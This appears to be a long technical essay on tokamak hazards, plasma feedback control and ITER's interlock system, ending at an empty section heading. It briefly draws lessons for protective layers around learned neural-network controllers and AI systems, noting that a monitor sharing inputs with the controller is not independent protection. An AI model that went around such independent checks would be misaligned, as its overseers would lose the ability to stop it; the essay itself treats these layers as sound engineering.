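# Protective interlocks and plasma control in tokamaks, and what their separation suggests for safety layers around learned controllers

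## What a tokamak is and what can damage it

A tokamak is a machine that uses magnetic fields to hold a plasma, a very hot gas of charged particles, inside a ring-shaped vessel. Researchers build tokamaks to study nuclear fusion, the process that powers the Sun, and hope eventually to run power plants on it. The usual fuel is a mixture of deuterium and tritium, two heavy forms of hydrogen, which fuse under less extreme conditions than any other fuel. The mixture must still be heated to more than 100 million degrees, so the magnetic field has to keep the plasma off the walls.

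The largest tokamak is ITER, which the European Union, China, India, Japan, Korea, Russia and the United States are building in southern France. According to Xinhua's *세계 최대 '인공태양' 건설 '착착'...내년 2분기 토카막 모듈 설치 완료 예정* (2026), a Korean-language news report, workers had installed seven of the machine's nine modules by late November 2026, and the project plans to install the other two by the second quarter of 2027. Because ITER is unfinished, its figures are design values, and experience of real damage comes from older machines.

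A tokamak has a plasma control system, the computers that steer the plasma by commanding coils, heating and fuelling, and a separate interlock layer that protects the machine. The interlock layer can block or end operation whatever the plasma control system is doing. Engineers have traditionally built plasma controllers from models they can inspect. Some have now tried learned controllers, usually neural networks, whose behaviour comes from training. Rimini (2026), in *Tokamak Operations*, gives the example of a network that steered the Swiss tokamak TCV in work published in 2022. Nobody can fully verify what such a network will do in every state it might encounter, so the question is whether the same split between controller and interlock can still bound its behaviour. This matters for fusion and for AI systems in other settings, where people propose similar protective layers.

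### How the machine holds a plasma

Charged particles spiral along magnetic field lines and cross them only slowly. They would escape from the ends of a straight bundle of field lines, so a tokamak bends the bundle into a ring. In ITER, 18 D-shaped toroidal field coils do this ("toroidal" means the long way round the ring). Each coil is 17 metres high and the field at the centre of the plasma is 5.3 tesla, according to *The role and distinctive features of ITER* (Federici, Casci and colleagues, 2026), a chapter of the project's engineering handbook.

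A toroidal field cannot confine the plasma on its own, because it is stronger on the inner side of the ring than on the outer side, which makes particles drift out. Twisting the field lines into helices counteracts this drift. In a tokamak, most of the twist comes from an electric current through the plasma itself, up to 15 million amperes (15 MA) in ITER. This current produces a field in the poloidal direction, the short way round. Because the current helps confine the plasma, confinement is lost if the current is lost.

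A central solenoid, a stack of six coils in the hole of the ring, drives the current. It acts as the primary winding of a transformer and the plasma as the secondary, so a changing current in the solenoid induces a current in the plasma. The poloidal field coils, six horizontal rings up to 24 metres across that lie outside the toroidal coils, shape the plasma and hold its position. They also stretch it into a tall cross-section, which improves performance but makes the plasma vertically unstable, so ITER has extra copper coils inside the vessel for fast corrections. All the large coils are superconducting. Helium cools them to about 4 degrees above absolute zero, where they carry tens of thousands of amperes without resistance.

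ITER's vessel is a double-walled steel ring, 19.4 metres across, with water between its walls to carry off heat and absorb neutrons. Tungsten armour faces the plasma. The divertor, at the bottom of the vessel, receives most of the escaping heat and particles. The plasma current heats the plasma the way a current heats a wire, but not enough, so ITER adds microwaves, radio waves and beams of fast neutral atoms. The atoms must be neutral because the magnetic field would deflect charged ones. Fuel enters as gas or frozen pellets.

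Tokamaks work in pulses. Operators let a little gas into the vessel, and the solenoid induces a voltage that turns the gas into plasma. During ramp-up, the current rises and the plasma's cross-section changes from round to elongated. Heating and further fuelling then bring ITER to its planned output of about 500 megawatts, which it should hold for 300 to 500 seconds. Before the solenoid runs out of flux, the control system cuts the fuelling, lets the fusion power fall, and ramps the plasma current down. This takes heat and current out of the plasma gradually, and most of the hazards to the machine come from losing them faster.

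### How much energy is stored

Most of ITER's energy sits in its magnets, and published figures for it differ by a factor of more than two. Federici and colleagues give a total of 51 gigajoules (GJ), as does ITER's *Magnets*, the project's public description of the coils. Zaera-Sanz, Búrdalo and colleagues, in *Design, Development and Implementation of a Dependable Interlocking Prototype for the ITER*, give "more than 50". The breakdowns differ mainly over the central solenoid:

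| Source | Toroidal coils (GJ) | Central solenoid (GJ) | Poloidal coils (GJ) | Correction coils (GJ) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Federici and colleagues | about 40 | 7 | 4 | not given |
| ITER | 41 | 6.4 | 4 | not given |
| Zaera-Sanz and colleagues | 41 | 4 | 4 | about 1 |

Vergara (2013), in *The ITER Interlock System*, gives a much larger figure, about 100 GJ. According to Mitchell (2026), in *Magnets Systems Including Vessel Coils*, the 1998 design of ITER was a bigger machine whose magnets stored about 100 GJ, and the project had shrunk it by 2001. Vergara's figure probably comes from that earlier design. Mitchell gives 40 GJ for the smaller machine, which matches the toroidal coils alone. The figure to use for the whole set is about 51 GJ. By Mitchell's rule of thumb, one gigajoule can melt about a tonne of steel.

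The plasma holds far less energy than the magnets. Karkinsky, Carvalho and colleagues (2026), in *Configurable real-time emergency pulse termination system for investment protection in ITER's interlock*, put its heat at more than 350 megajoules (MJ). The plasma current can also release magnetic energy, which Federici and colleagues put at about 600 MJ and Lehnen at 395 MJ inside the vessel. Even with the larger estimate, the plasma holds about a fiftieth of the energy in the magnets.

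But the plasma can lose that energy very quickly. ITER's designers assume that its heat could escape in 1 to 10 milliseconds, a rate of 35 to 350 gigawatts. Federici and colleagues expect a disrupting plasma to melt divertor tiles locally once its heat passes 25 MJ, and to melt the first wall locally at plasma currents above about 6 MA. At full performance, ITER's plasma will hold 14 times the heat threshold, and they warn that even the first phases of operation will involve enough energy to melt components.

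### Disruptions and vertical displacement

A disruption is a sudden loss of plasma confinement that dumps the plasma's heat and current into the machine. It starts with a small disturbance that grows exponentially. The introduction to *Axisymmetric predictions for mitigated and vertically unstable disruptions in ITER with runaway* explains that large instabilities then interact and scramble the magnetic field, and most of the heat escapes, which takes about a millisecond in many existing machines. Physicists call this heat loss the thermal quench. In ITER, between 80 and 100 per cent of the heat would go to the divertor.

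When the plasma loses its heat, its electrical resistance rises by orders of magnitude and its current dies away, a process called the current quench. This decay can damage the machine if it is too fast or too slow. A fast decay induces eddy currents in the surrounding metal, which interact with the main magnetic field and subject the components to forces several times their weight. Lehnen gives 35 milliseconds as the shortest decay that ITER's structure can withstand. A slow decay gives the plasma time to drift into the wall, and part of its current, up to 40 per cent in the design assumptions, then passes through the vessel as a "halo current". For a 15 MA plasma, *Runaway electron generation in ITER mitigated disruptions with improved physics models* (2026) gives an acceptable window of 50 to 150 milliseconds.

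A third danger comes from the collapsing current, which induces a strong electric field around the ring. Drag on an electron falls as its speed rises, so an electron that is already fast enough keeps accelerating. It can also knock slower electrons past the same threshold, so these runaway electrons multiply in an avalanche. For ITER, Lehnen gives a runaway current of up to 10 MA with 15 to 150 MJ of energy. Federici and colleagues allow for hundreds of megajoules and stress how uncertain such estimates are. They write that at a plasma current of 15 MA, as few as a thousand fast electrons left over from the thermal quench might be enough to start a dangerous avalanche. The resulting beam could damage the wall badly enough to cause water leaks. Existing tokamaks offer only limited evidence because the avalanche should be much stronger in ITER than in any of them.

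Disruptions are fairly common. ITER's designers assumed a frequency of about 10 per cent, and the machine will carry a disruption mitigation system, which injects frozen pellets to spread the heat and reduce the forces. Rimini, who heads tokamak operations at the UK Atomic Energy Authority, says that disruptions at JET, the large European tokamak in England, produced forces of around 500 tonnes that rolled the whole vessel by as much as half a centimetre, and that one disruption melted part of the vessel's upper interior. Some disruptions come from instabilities in the plasma, others from engineering faults, including faults in control.

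In a vertical displacement event, the plasma moves up or down as a whole and touches the wall before it loses its heat, rather than after. Federici and colleagues attribute one class of these events to a failure of the poloidal field control. They assume that this class will occur in 1 per cent of ITER's pulses, with 1 to 5 seconds between the start of the drift and contact with the wall. Halo currents then cross the main field at right angles and exert large forces on the vessel. JET's engineers had to reinforce their vessel against these forces. When a control failure causes the event, a protection layer that relied on the same controller would be of little use.

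### Coils and heating beams

A superconducting coil must stay cold to carry current without resistance. If a short length of conductor warms too much, it becomes resistive, the current heats it further, and the warm region spreads. This is called a quench, and it is different from the thermal and current quenches of a plasma. The protection system has to detect it early and divert the coil's energy into resistors outside the machine.

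A quench is hard to detect. Mitchell gives its early sign in the central solenoid as 0.1 to 0.5 volts, in a coil where normal pulsed operation induces around 10,000 volts. Engineers also cannot fully test the detectors, because they do not know what events will start a quench and probably cannot simulate them. If a single coil quenches and fails to discharge, up to about 3 GJ ends up in it, melting parts of the coil and ruining it. In a worse case, one toroidal coil quenches and none of the 18 discharges. Up to 40 GJ could then flow into the quenched coil, enough to melt through both shells of the vessel locally.

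The heating systems can also do damage, even when they work as intended. A neutral beam heats the plasma only if the plasma strips electrons from the incoming atoms and so traps them. Atoms that pass through intact hit the opposite wall, an effect called shine-through. Each of ITER's beam injectors should deliver 16.5 megawatts. Less dense plasma stops less of the beam. *ITER NBI operational window and power availability constraints due to shine-through losses* explains that the limit on wall heating therefore restricts when the beams can run and sets a minimum plasma density, though a lower density may be harmless with the beams off.

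### Three tiers of control

*An Overview of the ITER Interlock and Safety Systems* (Scibile, Journeaux and colleagues, 2009) describes three separate tiers of control that ITER uses against these hazards. The plasma control system runs the pulse and tries to keep the plasma away from its limits. The interlock layer protects the machine's coils, vessel, wall and heating equipment. The safety system protects people and the environment, mainly by confining radioactive material. Individual plant systems also have their own local limits, but the paper notes that a combination of systems can be dangerous even when each one is within its limits. The central interlock and safety systems exist for those cases.

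In the design described by ITER's *Plant Description Document* (2001), the interlock system protected personnel as well as the machine, alongside a safety-class system for shutting down the fusion power. Today the interlock system protects only what the project calls its investment. The safety system must meet stricter rules because tritium and neutron-activated steel make ITER a licensed nuclear installation under French law.

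A quench in a toroidal coil shows how much the two aims differ. The interlock layer relies on the voltage detectors to save the coil. The safety tier has its own detector, which senses helium flowing out of the coils. It takes close to 10 seconds to respond, because a faster setting would cause many false alarms. Mitchell states that local melting will have ruined the coil by then. But the discharge still removes most of the magnetic energy, and the vessel keeps its radioactive contents inside. The safety system has therefore succeeded, even though the interlock layer has failed to prevent about the worst damage a magnet can suffer.

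In practice, the separation between the interlock layer and the safety tier is less clean. Mitchell calls it notional, since any event that damages the machine will involve the nuclear regulator even if no radiation escapes. The distinction still affects which lessons from tokamaks apply to AI systems. The interlock layer protects an asset for its owners, who can weigh the damage prevented against the operating time lost. When an AI system could harm people outside the organisation that runs it, its safeguards are more like the safety tier, so evidence that interlocks work well does not automatically apply to them.

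Rimini makes a similar distinction between uses of AI in fusion, expecting machine learning to help with modelling, planning and plasma control but urging scepticism about using it for safety-critical functions and magnet protection. Rimini also asks for explainable models and measured uncertainty.

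## How feedback control holds an unstable plasma

A plasma control system measures the magnetic field around the plasma, calculates where the plasma is, compares that with a target and adjusts the voltages on the coils. It repeats this cycle thousands of times a second. Subbotin, Sorokin and colleagues (2025) describe the control system on DIII-D, a mid-sized American tokamak where they tested a learned replacement. DIII-D normally runs two loops at once, one controlling the plasma's shape 4,000 times a second and the other controlling its vertical position 20,000 times a second.

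### One control cycle

The plasma is too hot to put sensors inside it, so the shape-control loop uses measurements from instruments around it. Small probes measure the local magnetic field, and wire loops measure magnetic flux, the total field passing through each loop. Other sensors measure the currents in the coils and the plasma.

None of these readings gives the plasma's edge directly. A program called rtEFIT infers it from the balance of forces. In equilibrium, the magnetic force on the plasma's current cancels the outward push of its pressure:

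**J** × **B** = ∇p

Here **J** is the current density, **B** the magnetic field and ∇p the pressure gradient. For a ring-shaped plasma, this condition becomes the Grad-Shafranov equation, which links the flux at each point of the cross-section to the current there. The program looks for an approximate solution that best fits the sensor readings. The plasma's edge is the outermost closed contour of constant flux. Subbotin and colleagues put the computing time of such programs at 1 to 2 milliseconds per step. The shape loop runs every 0.25 milliseconds, so it presumably reuses parts of an older reconstruction between updates.

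The controller then computes the error. Operators choose control points that the edge should pass through. Since the flux is the same all along the edge, the controller can compare the flux at each control point with the flux at a reference point on the edge. If the difference is zero, the edge passes through the control point. Wai, Boyer and colleagues (2026), in *A tutorial on inversion-based shape control with design application to NSTX-U*, recommend this method over measuring gaps in centimetres because flux, unlike distance, responds linearly to the coil currents.

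The controller must then turn many errors into many coil commands, although each coil moves several parts of the edge at once. One of the most common designs uses a linear model of the plasma's response, δy = T δI, where δI is a small change in the coil currents, δy is the resulting change in shape, and the matrix T comes from a physics model. If e is the list of errors (target minus measurement), the correction is roughly δI = T⁺e, where T⁺ is the pseudo-inverse of T. This separates the problem into single errors, which engineers can tune one at a time with a proportional-integral-derivative (PID) rule:

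u(t) = K_p e(t) + K_i ∫ e dt + K_d de/dt

The command u depends on the present error, the error accumulated over time and the error's rate of change. Engineers tune the three gains K. On DIII-D, the commands go to 18 shaping coils through choppers, which set the voltage on each coil.

The vertical loop skips the reconstruction because it has only 0.05 milliseconds per cycle. It estimates the plasma's height from a weighted sum of magnetic probe signals and uses a PID rule to drive the vertical control coils. The system then adds the two loops' commands. Walker, De Vries and colleagues report in *Introduction to Tokamak Plasma Control* that TCV, the Swiss tokamak, divides the work among three loops running at 50, 10 and 1 kHz.

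Control theorists have developed more powerful methods than PID, but Walker and colleagues write that tokamaks do not routinely use them. Operators say the results are hard to interpret. When an advanced controller misbehaves, only a specialist can find out why, and operators often go back to the simpler controller.

### Vertical instability and its growth law

A round plasma in a purely vertical field does not tend to run away vertically. To stretch it, the coils must apply a curved field, which pulls the top half up and the bottom half down. These forces cancel when the plasma is exactly in the middle. If it moves up slightly, the upward force becomes larger than the downward force and pulls it further up, and the same happens in the other direction.

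The plasma has so little mass that inertia hardly slows this motion. The surrounding metal vessel does slow it, because the moving plasma induces eddy currents there that push back. Electrical resistance makes these currents decay, and the plasma drifts as they do. The currents last longer in large machines and thick walls, so the instability grows more slowly.

Near equilibrium, engineers describe the system by a vector x of the currents in the coils, vessel and plasma, which obeys dx/dt = Ax + Bu, where u is the set of coil voltages. Without any correction from the coils, each eigenvector of the matrix A changes independently as exp(λt), where λ is its eigenvalue. An elongated plasma has one eigenvalue with a positive real part. This is the growth rate γ, and a displacement along that eigenvector follows

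z(t) = z₀ exp(γt)

where z₀ is the initial displacement. The time to grow tenfold is ln(10)/γ, or about 2.3/γ.

Growth rates differ widely between machines, and Wai and colleagues collected sample values for several. Nelson, Garnier and colleagues calculated the rate for SPARC, a thick-walled machine under construction in the United States (*Implications of Vertical Stability Control on the SPARC Tokamak*, 2024). The highest value in the table comes from TCV, where Degrave, Felici and colleagues stretched a plasma to a height 1.9 times its width (*Magnetic control of tokamak plasmas through deep reinforcement learning*, 2022).

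| Tokamak | Growth rate (per second) | Time to grow tenfold | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| ITER (design) | 5–20 | 115–460 ms | Wai and colleagues |
| KSTAR | 20 | 115 ms | Wai and colleagues |
| NSTX-U | 30–120 | 19–77 ms | Wai and colleagues |
| SPARC (design) | up to about 100 | 23 ms or more | Nelson and colleagues |
| DIII-D | 100–400 | 6–23 ms | Wai and colleagues |
| TCV, elongation 1.9 | 1,400 | 1.6 ms | Degrave and colleagues |

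Degrave and colleagues give the TCV growth rate as "1.4 kHz", which means 1,400 per second rather than 1,400 cycles per second, because this kind of growth does not oscillate. They computed it from a spectral decomposition of the linearised equations, which gives the eigenvalue γ in inverse seconds. Wai and colleagues, two of whom also worked on the TCV paper, likewise list growth rates in hertz and define the growth time as 1/γ, with no factor of 2π. If the TCV figure were in cycles per second, γ would be about 8,800 per second and the plasma would be even harder to hold.

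The controller in the TCV experiment acted every 0.1 milliseconds. In that time an uncorrected displacement grows by about 15 per cent (a factor of exp(0.14)). It doubles in 0.5 milliseconds and grows tenfold in 1.6. A displacement of 1 millimetre would reach 10 centimetres after 3.3 milliseconds, if the linear law still held at that size. TCV's vessel is only about 51 centimetres wide and 1.5 metres high.

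Delays therefore matter a great deal. Wai and colleagues' rule of thumb is that they should be 30 to 100 times shorter than the growth time 1/γ. That allows at least half a millisecond on ITER but only 7 to 23 microseconds for the TCV plasma. The TCV controller held the plasma even though its cycle was much longer than that, so the rule describes comfortable operation rather than a hard limit.

Coil power supplies also have a maximum voltage. If the plasma has moved too far, even full voltage cannot reverse its motion in time. Engineers measure this limit by computing the largest sudden jump, up or down, from which the controller could bring the plasma back. Wai and colleagues express the jump as a fraction of the plasma's minor radius, which is half its width. They associate about 2 per cent with loss of control, more than 5 per cent with safe operation and more than 10 per cent with robust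 operation. Nelson and colleagues used a 5 per cent jump to set the power supply requirements for SPARC. The largest jump marks one edge of the recoverable set, the states from which a given controller can still keep the system within its limits.

### What a slower protection layer can still do

According to Walker and colleagues, injecting material to mitigate a disruption takes at least several tens of milliseconds. At a growth rate of 1,400 per second, an uncontrolled plasma would hit the wall long before then, so a protection layer this slow can only limit the damage, for instance by cutting the heating power and slowing the loss of current.

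ITER's plasma should move more slowly. At a growth rate of 20 per second, a displacement grows by about 80 per cent in 30 milliseconds, so there may be time to inject material before the plasma touches the wall. But the injection would end the plasma. Only a working controller can bring a displaced plasma back under control, and switching the controller off is not a safe default, because the instability then grows unchecked.

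Loss of vertical control is a common cause of failed pulses on some machines. In *Reinforcement learning for vertical position control on the EXL-50U spherical tokamak*, Xing, Ma and colleagues (2026) examined 251 pulses on EXL-50U, a Chinese machine that routinely uses a PID loop for vertical control. The plasma disrupted in 95 of them, and vertical displacement accounted for 77 per cent of the identified causes. They stress that this share depends on the experimental campaign. The share is also higher than at JET, where about 41 per cent of disruptions in one large database showed the current asymmetries that accompany vertical displacement.

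### Tearing modes, density and heat load

The control system has more time for some other tasks, such as suppressing tearing modes, in which the plasma's nested magnetic surfaces break up locally into closed loops called islands. Heat crosses an island easily, which flattens the pressure there. Part of the plasma's current depends on differences in pressure, so this current falls inside the island, which makes the island grow. A large island can degrade confinement and cause a disruption.

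Small islands often shrink by themselves, and only those above a certain size keep growing. A disturbance elsewhere in the plasma can create an island of that size. The controller removes it by aiming a microwave beam at the island to drive a current that replaces the missing one. Once the island is small enough, it disappears without further help, so tearing modes don't need constant correction as the vertical instability does. Humphreys, Ambrosino and colleagues (2015), in *Novel aspects of plasma control in ITER*, explain that ITER will switch the beam off after suppressing a mode, because the power it uses reduces the net gain from fusion.

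The system controls density mainly through fuelling. The density must stay above the shine-through limit while the beams run, but a density that is too high can cause a disruption. To protect the divertor, the system can add impurities such as neon or nitrogen, which radiate some of the heat away before it reaches the tiles.

These tasks compete for equipment. On ITER, the microwave system has to heat the plasma as well as suppress tearing modes, and fuelling affects both the density and the fusion power. Humphreys and colleagues count about 45 diagnostic systems and 20 actuator systems, which the controller must use to regulate dozens to hundreds of quantities. The controller needs rules for which task comes first, and the rules have to change when something breaks.

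### Handling exceptions

Ordinary feedback can correct for many disturbances. Walker and colleagues use the term "exception" for an event that requires a different control approach, such as the failure of an important actuator. The control system may then change its target, use other equipment or end the pulse early.

Feedback control can also act before anything fails. A vertical controller normally regulates the plasma's position, but *On the feasibility of model-based feedback control of vertical instability growth rate* (2026) points out that position is a poor guide to stability. A plasma can sit at its target height while changes in its shape or internal current push the instability's growth rate towards the limit of what the coils can handle. *Vertical instability studies and novel real-time metrics applications for proximity controller development* describes a "proximity controller"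 built for TCV that estimates the growth rate during the pulse and acts to keep the plasma stable. *Development and Experimental Qualification of Novel Disruption Prevention Techniques on DIII-D* (Barr, 2021) reports a similar controller.

The TCV version uses a fast model that treats the plasma as a rigid body. Wai and colleagues warn that rigid models tend to underestimate the growth rate by a factor of 1.5 to 2. Without a correction or a wide margin, a controller that relies on such a model will therefore steer away too late.

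Vu, Felici and colleagues (2020), in *Integrated real-time supervisory management for off-normal-event handling and feedback control*, built a more general system for TCV. It gives each unwanted event one of five danger levels and translates that into one of five reaction levels. From the reactions to all current events, a supervisor program then selects a scenario:

- **Normal:** continue as planned.
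- **Recovery:** add tasks that deal with the problem, such as suppressing a tearing mode.
- **Backup:** continue with a different target, such as a lower pressure.
- **Soft shutdown:** end the pulse in a controlled way.
- **Mitigation:** reduce the harm from a disruption that the system can no longer avoid.

An event that has reached one of the last two reaction levels cannot return to a lower one.

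Vu and colleagues tested the system by slowly raising the density towards the point where the plasma was expected to disrupt. As the plasma approached the limit, the system slowed the rise in gas flow and increased the heating. After the plasma crossed a second threshold, the supervisor selected the recovery scenario, which froze the gas flow and requested maximum heating. They had also programmed a soft shutdown for a third threshold, but the plasma disrupted before reaching it, which shows that a soft shutdown is useless if its threshold lies beyond the real limit. The experiment was meant to bring the plasma close to the limit for study, so the disruption does not show that the system is bad at avoiding one.

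Exceptions can also interfere with each other. Walker and colleagues describe a case in which the response to one fault turns off an actuator needed for a later, more serious fault. A system on DIII-D, KSTAR and the Chinese tokamak EAST handles such sequences by setting priorities. *Implementing a Finite-State Off-Normal & Fault Response (ONFR) System* (Eidietis, 2018) reports that the system safely ended a highly unstable plasma after a tearing mode stopped rotating and hardware failed.

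Barr (2020) sets general goals for how much each stage should contribute. Continuous control should prevent more than 99 per cent of disruptions, temporary changes of scenario less than 0.9 per cent, and rapid controlled shutdown less than 0.09 per cent, leaving less than 0.01 per cent for mitigation. The EXL-50U figures suggest how far an experimental machine can be from these targets.

### Why exception handling is not independent protection

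The plasma control system, which Vu and colleagues call the "first line of defense" against disruptions, protects the machine but shares too much with the controllers to count as a separate layer. In their design, the event monitor and the controllers get the plasma's state from the same reconstruction programs. If a faulty sensor gives a wrong position, the controller may push the plasma the wrong way while the monitor reports that everything is normal. Walker and colleagues note that sensor faults, actuator faults and control errors are often what destabilises a plasma.

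The responses also depend on the controllers. A soft shutdown takes time, and an elongated plasma needs vertical control throughout. If the vertical control loop has failed, the supervisor can still select a soft shutdown, but nothing can carry it out.

The rules are also easy to change. On TCV, operators can edit the thresholds between pulses through the same interface they use to program the experiment. Rimini describes a similar arrangement at JET, where one tool programmed the magnetic control, the heating and fuelling, and the configurable part of machine protection. This suits researchers who try a new plasma every day, but a mistake in preparing a pulse can affect both the controller and its exception handling. Rimini places hardwired interlocks and disruption mitigation behind these functions, and notes that the plasma control system can use more configurable software than the levels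 behind it.

ITER separates plasma control from its protective interlocks but lets them cooperate. *Preliminary Exception Handling Analysis for the ITER Plasma Control System* (Raupp, 2016) lists three jobs for exception handling: improving continuous control, shutting the plasma down in critical situations, and helping the interlock systems end a pulse. In the scheme CERN (2016) presented, ITER's interlocks act when the plasma control system loses control. They may get help from whatever part of that system still works, but they must be able to protect the machine without it.

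## How the interlock layer is built

ITER's interlock layer has its own controllers, networks and operators' desk, but not its own sensors and actuators. Barrera, Ruiz and colleagues explain in *Implementation of ITER Fast Plant Interlock System Using FPGAs with cRIO* that the sensors and actuators belong to the individual plant systems, such as the coil power supplies or the cooling water. A stuck switch in one of those systems can therefore prevent a trip even if the interlock layer works correctly.

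### Local and central interlocks

Each major plant system has its own interlock, and a central interlock coordinates them. Marqueta and Vergara (2013), in *ITER Machine Protection & Interlocks*, describe local and central protective functions. In a local function, one plant's interlock detects a fault, acts on its own equipment and reports the event to the central interlock. In a central function, the fault needs a response in another plant system, so the interlock that detects it sends a message to the central interlock, which selects a response and sends a command to the other plant's interlock. Vergara counted about 130 interlock functions in 2013 and expected more, since the machine's design was still changing.

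The 2013 design divided the central interlock into four modules. The supervisor module handles alarms, tracks the operating state and manages masks, which are commands to ignore a particular signal or function. The systems module covers utilities such as electrical power and vacuum, and the coil module covers the magnets. The plasma module needs faster hardware than the others and exchanges signals with the plasma control system. By 2026 the project also had an Advanced Protection System, which Karkinsky and colleagues describe as a set of modules for plasma-related protection alongside the central and plant interlocks.

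Two networks connect these parts. One is duplicated and carries only interlock events and commands. The other carries monitoring data, archives and settings. The interlock operators' desk connects directly to the central interlock and has no link to the network that operators use to run the rest of the plant.

The interlock layer can refuse or withdraw permission for a plant system to operate. It can also switch off the heating, discharge the coils into resistors and trigger the disruption mitigation system. Where there is time, it can first signal the plasma control system to change the course of the pulse. Many protection systems respond to an internal fault by putting every output into its safe state. On ITER this is the last resort, because it could stop the machine for a long time and a fast discharge wears out the coils.

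CERN built a prototype interlock for ITER's magnets. Zaera-Sanz and colleagues wrote its logic as a set of states with fixed rules for moving between them. Before the coils may carry current, the quench detectors, discharge units, power converters and cooling system must all signal that they are ready, and an operator must give a permit. If the cooling or a power converter then fails, the interlock lowers the current slowly. If a detector signals a quench, the interlock triggers a fast discharge. A fast discharge of the toroidal coils also discharges all the other coils, and an operator has to rearm the system before anyone can power them again.

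### Three technologies

Engineers chose the hardware for each function based on its speed and complexity. Vergara assigns simple functions to hardwired current loops, whatever their speed. Medium-complexity functions go to programmable logic controllers if a slow response is acceptable and to field-programmable gate arrays otherwise. As of 2013, the project had not chosen a technology for high-complexity functions.

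A current loop is an electrical circuit that runs through all the systems involved in protecting a set of coils. Current flows steadily in normal operation. Any of the systems can open the circuit, and the discharge units and power converters respond to the loss of current by discharging the coils. A cut wire also stops the current, so a broken loop tends to cause a false trip rather than a missed one. The signal to discharge reaches every system without passing through software in the central interlock. In the CERN prototype, two different programs on two kinds of processor monitor each loop and can open it, which makes it less likely that one software error will disable both.

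A programmable logic controller (PLC) is an industrial computer that repeatedly reads its inputs, runs a program and sets its outputs. ITER uses safety-rated PLCs from Siemens. *PLC systems* (Marqueta and Vergara, 2013) describes how they detect their own errors. If the program computes C = A OR B, the controller also computes D = (NOT A) AND (NOT B). D should always equal NOT C, so any mismatch triggers a fault response. The controllers also number their messages, add checksums and use timers to detect missing messages. For the central interlock, a second processor in another building can take over if the first fails.

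These precautions slowed the system in the first tests. The redundant configuration added considerable delay, and recovery after a power cut took unacceptably long. Interlock functions ran close to their time limits, although a faster processor later helped a great deal.

A field-programmable gate array (FPGA) is a chip whose circuits engineers can configure for a particular task. It can run many operations in parallel with predictable timing, whereas a PLC works through its instructions in order. According to ITER (2016), no commercial product both met the required integrity level and responded in less than 1 millisecond. The project therefore adapted a general-purpose product, National Instruments' CompactRIO. The resulting "double-decker" design has two chassis, each with its own FPGA, that run in parallel and exchange their status. Both chassis continuously test their input and output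 modules.

### How fast the interlocks respond

Published response times range from microseconds to hundreds of milliseconds, mainly because they cover different parts of the chain:

| Response time | What it covers | Source |
|---|---|---|
| 5–20 µs | Fast plant controller, low-voltage digital input to output | Barrera and colleagues |
| 41–89 µs | Fast plant controller, analogue input to digital output | Barrera and colleagues |
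| 143–643 µs | Fast plant controller, 24-volt digital input to output | Barrera and colleagues |
| 41–91 µs | Plant interlock to central interlock and back, over 1 km of fibre each way (calculated) | ITER |
| 5.74 ms | Magnet prototype, FPGA-based processor and mechanical relay | Zaera-Sanz and colleagues |
| 20.4 ms | Magnet prototype, PLC and mechanical relay | Zaera-Sanz and colleagues |

Other figures indicate which functions each technology should serve. Vergara assigns the fast hardware to functions that need a response within 100 microseconds to 300 milliseconds. Barrera and colleagues put the boundary between fast hardware and PLCs at 100 milliseconds for plant interlocks and 300 milliseconds for central functions. *Advancing the ITER interlock system* (Brans, 2020), a news article from the project, gives the fast range as "100-300 ms". That is probably a misprint for 100 microseconds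 to 300 milliseconds, since the article assigns functions between 100 milliseconds and 1 second to the PLCs.

The figures in the table exclude the time a sensor system needs to recognise a fault. To avoid false trips, ITER's quench detectors may take up to a second to confirm a quench. The central interlock then has at most 500 milliseconds to start the discharge, and the prototype's 20 milliseconds are a small part of that. The electronics should also be fast enough for plasma faults, because a vertical displacement in ITER takes at least 115 milliseconds to grow tenfold.

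### Voting between redundant channels

A single channel can fail "blind" and miss a real emergency, or it can cause a false trip. Adding channels reduces one risk but may increase the other. In a one-out-of-two scheme (1oo2), either channel can trip the machine, so an emergency is missed only if both are blind, but a false signal from either one stops operation. In a two-out-of-two scheme (2oo2), both channels must signal a trip, so one false signal does not stop operation, but one blind channel is enough to miss an emergency. A two-out-of-three scheme (2oo3) tolerates one channel failing in either way.

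Wagner, Apollonio and colleagues, in *Architecture for Interlock Systems*, calculated the effect for ITER's magnet loops. Their model has four switches in each line. Each switch opens falsely at a rate of 10⁻⁴ per hour and goes blind at 10⁻⁵ per hour, and real emergencies occur at 2 × 10⁻⁴ per hour. These are the results for 30 days of continuous operation:

| Scheme | Chance of a false trip | Missed trips per million periods |
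|---|---|---|
| 1oo1 | 23.3% | 399 |
| 1oo2 | 41.0% | 1.5 |
| 2oo2 | 5.7% | 797 |
| 1oo3 | 54.3% | 0.007 |
| 2oo3 | 14.2% | 4.6 |
| 3oo3 | 1.4% | 1,190 |

The false trips follow from simple probability. If λ is the false-opening rate of one switch, the chance that a line of four opens falsely within a time t is

p = 1 − exp(−4λt)

which is 0.25 for 30 days. In a 2oo3 scheme, at least two of the three lines must open, which has a probability of 3p² − 2p³, or about 16 per cent. The table's figure is slightly lower because a real emergency sometimes ends the period first.

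Zaera-Sanz and colleagues give strict targets for ITER of less than one missed trip in 1,000 years and less than one false trip in 20 years from faults in the interlock. The Large Hadron Collider, CERN's particle accelerator, can tolerate a few tens of false stops a year because they do not shorten the life of its equipment. For continuous operation, ITER's targets correspond to about 82 missed trips per million periods and a 0.4 per cent chance of a false trip per period. The 1oo2, 1oo3 and 2oo3 schemes meet the target for missed trips, but no scheme in the table meets the target for false trips.

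The outcome therefore depends on how often the switches open falsely. If they did so a tenth as often, the formula would give 2oo3 a false-trip chance of about 0.24 per cent, making it the only one of the six to meet both targets. Wagner and colleagues expected modern electronics to have lower false-trip rates than the highest they tested, and favoured 2oo3 for the magnet loops.

Their comparison leaves out schemes in which the channels test themselves for faults. In one-out-of-two with diagnostics (1oo2D), either channel can trip the machine, but a channel that detects its own fault can drop out and leave the other to provide protection. *Safety Instrumented Systems Verification*, an engineering textbook, compares generic versions of 1oo2D and two-out-of-three (2oo3). It gives 1oo2D a probability of failing to act of 2.1 × 10⁻⁵, against 6.7 × 10⁻⁵ for 2oo3, and a probability of a false trip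 of 0.9 × 10⁻⁵, against 1.6 × 10⁻⁵. With good enough diagnostics, two channels can be less likely than three to fail to act and less likely to trip falsely. If the self-tests miss many faults, 1oo2D loses this advantage.

ITER's magnet loops use 2oo3 voting, and its fast plant controllers can apply the same vote to signals from three sensors. Karkinsky and colleagues describe the pair of chassis in the central interlock as 1oo2D. Wagner and colleagues assume in their calculations that components fail independently, so a common-cause failure could make missed trips far more likely than the table shows.

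### What IEC 61508 requires

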